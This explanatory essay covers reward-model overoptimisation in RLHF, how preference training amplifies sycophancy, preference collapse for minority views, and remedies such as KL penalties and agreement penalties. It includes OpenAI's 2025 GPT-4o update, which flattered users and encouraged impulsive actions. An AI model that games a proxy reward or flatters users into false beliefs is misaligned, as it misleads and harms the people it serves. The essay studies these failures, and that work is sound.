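When Stiennon and colleagues trained too hard against an early reward model and the summaries got worse, the reward model still predicted that people would like them more. Eventually its scores ran against people's choices. (Training on ROUGE has the same problem.)

This is overoptimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every version of a model would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised answers for a proxy's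 score and checked them with the gold model.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each setting (this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty). For best-of-n, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak comes at a divergence of 4 nats, which means choosing the best of about 148 answers. At 16 nats, the whole improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

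Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy have true scores that are, on average, 1 point above average. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the average true score, but by less than the proxy score. For the true score to fall, the proxy's errors must follow a different pattern, for example by being larger among the unusual answers that heavy optimisation finds.

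Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that win rates, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same formula under DPO and similar methods as under reinforcement learning. Adding a correction for length didn't stop the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

More comparisons allow more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, in a simplified model, that the improvement is at most

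$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers' true scores, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt. If $p = 0.01$, the improvement is at most 3.3 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons and at most 4.5 with a million, so 100 times as much data raises the limit by only 37%.

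To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest, the best achievable score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2 = 0.992$), though $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990). Growth in proportion to $M$ fitted poorly (0.571).

Both the 2022 and 2026 experiments use a large reward model's scores as the ground truth. They measure how far a proxy can differ from the source of its labels, but not how far people's choices differ from what helps them.

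### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how preference training can increase it. Suppose a share $p$ of the starting model's answers agree with a user's false belief, and the reward model scores each of these $g$ points above the answers that correct it. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the exact solution for RLHF makes the share

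$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{g/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{g/\beta}}.$$

If 62% of raters choose the answer that agrees with a false belief over one that corrects it, the Bradley–Terry model scores the agreeing answer about 0.5 points higher. Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time. After training, it agrees 54% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. The same formula that made Model P include the ibuprofen warning more often can therefore also amplify a modest bias among raters, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the model agrees with the false belief almost every time.

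Real scores vary from answer to answer. Shapira and colleagues prove that weak optimisation increases sycophancy if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. With stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter more, so a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average.

They also argue that a starting model that almost never agrees with false beliefs is largely protected, but this holds only while optimisation is weak. In the example above, a model that starts with a 1% agreement rate rises to just 3% with $\beta = 0.5$, but to 60% with the stronger optimisation of $\beta = 0.1$.

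There is evidence that people's choices are biased towards answers that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues tested for this in 2023 using comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that the team found raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimising for preference models sometimes made answers less truthful. In 2026 experiments by Shapira and colleagues, reward models often favoured agreement, and this predicted the direction in which the trained models' behaviour shifted. Those experiments test the mechanism and don't measure how often users of current chatbots encounter sycophancy.

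OpenAI encountered the problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company didn't report an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

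Before the launch, the automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. The user test was poorly suited to catching the problem because, like the thumbs-up reward, it measured whether people liked the answers at the time. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for a bad decision may give the answer a thumbs-up and regret the decision a month later.

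### When people want different things

Raters can also disagree because they want different things, in which case no single answer is right for everyone. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that standard RLHF can almost eliminate a minority's preference, even if the reward model represents everyone's preferences perfectly. They call this preference collapse.

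Take their example of a user who asks for a drink suggestion, and suppose that 70% of people prefer coffee and 30% prefer tea. Under the Bradley–Terry model, coffee scores $\ln(7/3)$, or 0.85, points above tea. The solution for RLHF then gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{coffee})}{\pi^*(\text{tea})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{coffee})}{\pi_0(\text{tea})} \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the starting model suggests each drink equally often and $\beta = 1$, the trained model matches the 70/30 split. With $\beta = 0.1$, it suggests tea only about once in 4,800 answers. With no KL penalty, even a 51/49 split would make it suggest coffee every time. The penalty can also preserve a bias in the starting model. If that model suggests coffee 90% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the trained model suggests it 95% of the time.

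Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a reward for varied answers. The optimal model then gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, which matches how the reward model splits its preferences between answers. A version of this method reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for a Llama 2 model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model. The experiments did not measure how well the results matched people's preferences.

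Matching the split isn't always what users need, since a model shouldn't repeat a misconception as often as people favour it. Even for drinks, if a model doesn't know who is asking, matching the split would satisfy only 58% of people ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), while always suggesting coffee would satisfy 70%. It would do better to offer both drinks or ask which one the person prefers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality can't suit everyone.

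### How well do the remedies work?

A KL penalty limits the damage if it keeps the model close enough to the starting model. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.02 nats can change the share of sycophantic answers, or of any other kind of answer, by at most 10 percentage points. But useful training often goes much further. The 6.7-billion-parameter summarisation model reached 14 nats, where the inequality sets no useful limit. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

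Reward models score answers more accurately when trained on more comparisons. In the same study, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times made no difference. The slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found applies to comparisons chosen in advance. Collecting new comparisons of the model's latest answers might work better, because raters can then judge the answers that the reward model overrates.

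New comparisons from the same raters would repeat any bias they share. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers doesn't show whether the rater valued quality or agreement. This is a good argument against collecting more of the same data, but it is less convincing if developers change who the raters are or what they check, since different instructions can produce different choices.

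Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers extensively, after labellers in an earlier project had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor. The labellers practised on shared examples, got feedback and could discuss difficult cases in a chat room. They also wrote down what they thought each summary meant before reading the post, which revealed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. These steps probably contributed to the high agreement, but the study didn't test them separately. Removing the labels of people who agreed less with others did not improve the reward model.

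Written criteria can direct raters' attention to faults they might otherwise overlook. The rubric for rating summaries allowed at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy if a summary contained anything, however small, that the post didn't support. But raters may not judge each criterion separately. Hosking and colleagues included some answers written for a different prompt. These should have lost marks for relevance, but they were no more likely to be false or to contradict themselves. Crowdworkers still reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, perhaps because a bad first impression affected their other judgments.

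Developers also have to test whether a model follows the criteria. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, but it had no pre-release test for it. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add such tests and block releases over behavioural problems even when user tests looked good.

A more targeted remedy is to subtract points for agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, while keeping the model as close as possible to the standard RLHF solution. In the simple example, the penalty would subtract 0.5 points from the agreeing answers and keep their share at 30%. It doesn't remove the sycophancy already there. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and it shouldn't penalise a model for agreeing with a user who is right.

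### Is imitation sometimes the safer error?

Stiennon and colleagues suggest that training a car to imitate human drivers could be much less safe than training it to drive as people would prefer. Most people can recognise dangerous overtaking, even if they sometimes attempt it, and a car trained to imitate them would learn to attempt it too. Preferences are probably a better guide than demonstrations when people judge a task well but perform it unreliably.

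The opposite can hold when experts write the answers and non-experts judge them. A pharmacist writing about warfarin may know things that a crowdworker doesn't, and the crowdworker might prefer a more confident answer that is wrong. SFT on pharmacists' answers doesn't use a reward model, so there are no reward model errors for training to exploit, and it tends to preserve the variety in those answers. A developer can also have other pharmacists check the references before training. Reward model errors are harder to find in advance because some appear only in answers that the language model learns to write during training.

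Imitation has its own risks in medicine, though. The model may copy a pharmacist's certainty when answering a question about a drug interaction it never learned, and checking the reference answers won't reveal this because they could all be correct. Pharmacists can catch such errors by comparing the model's own answers. Their time is expensive, so a developer might use it for the questions where a wrong answer could do the most harm and limit any further optimisation.
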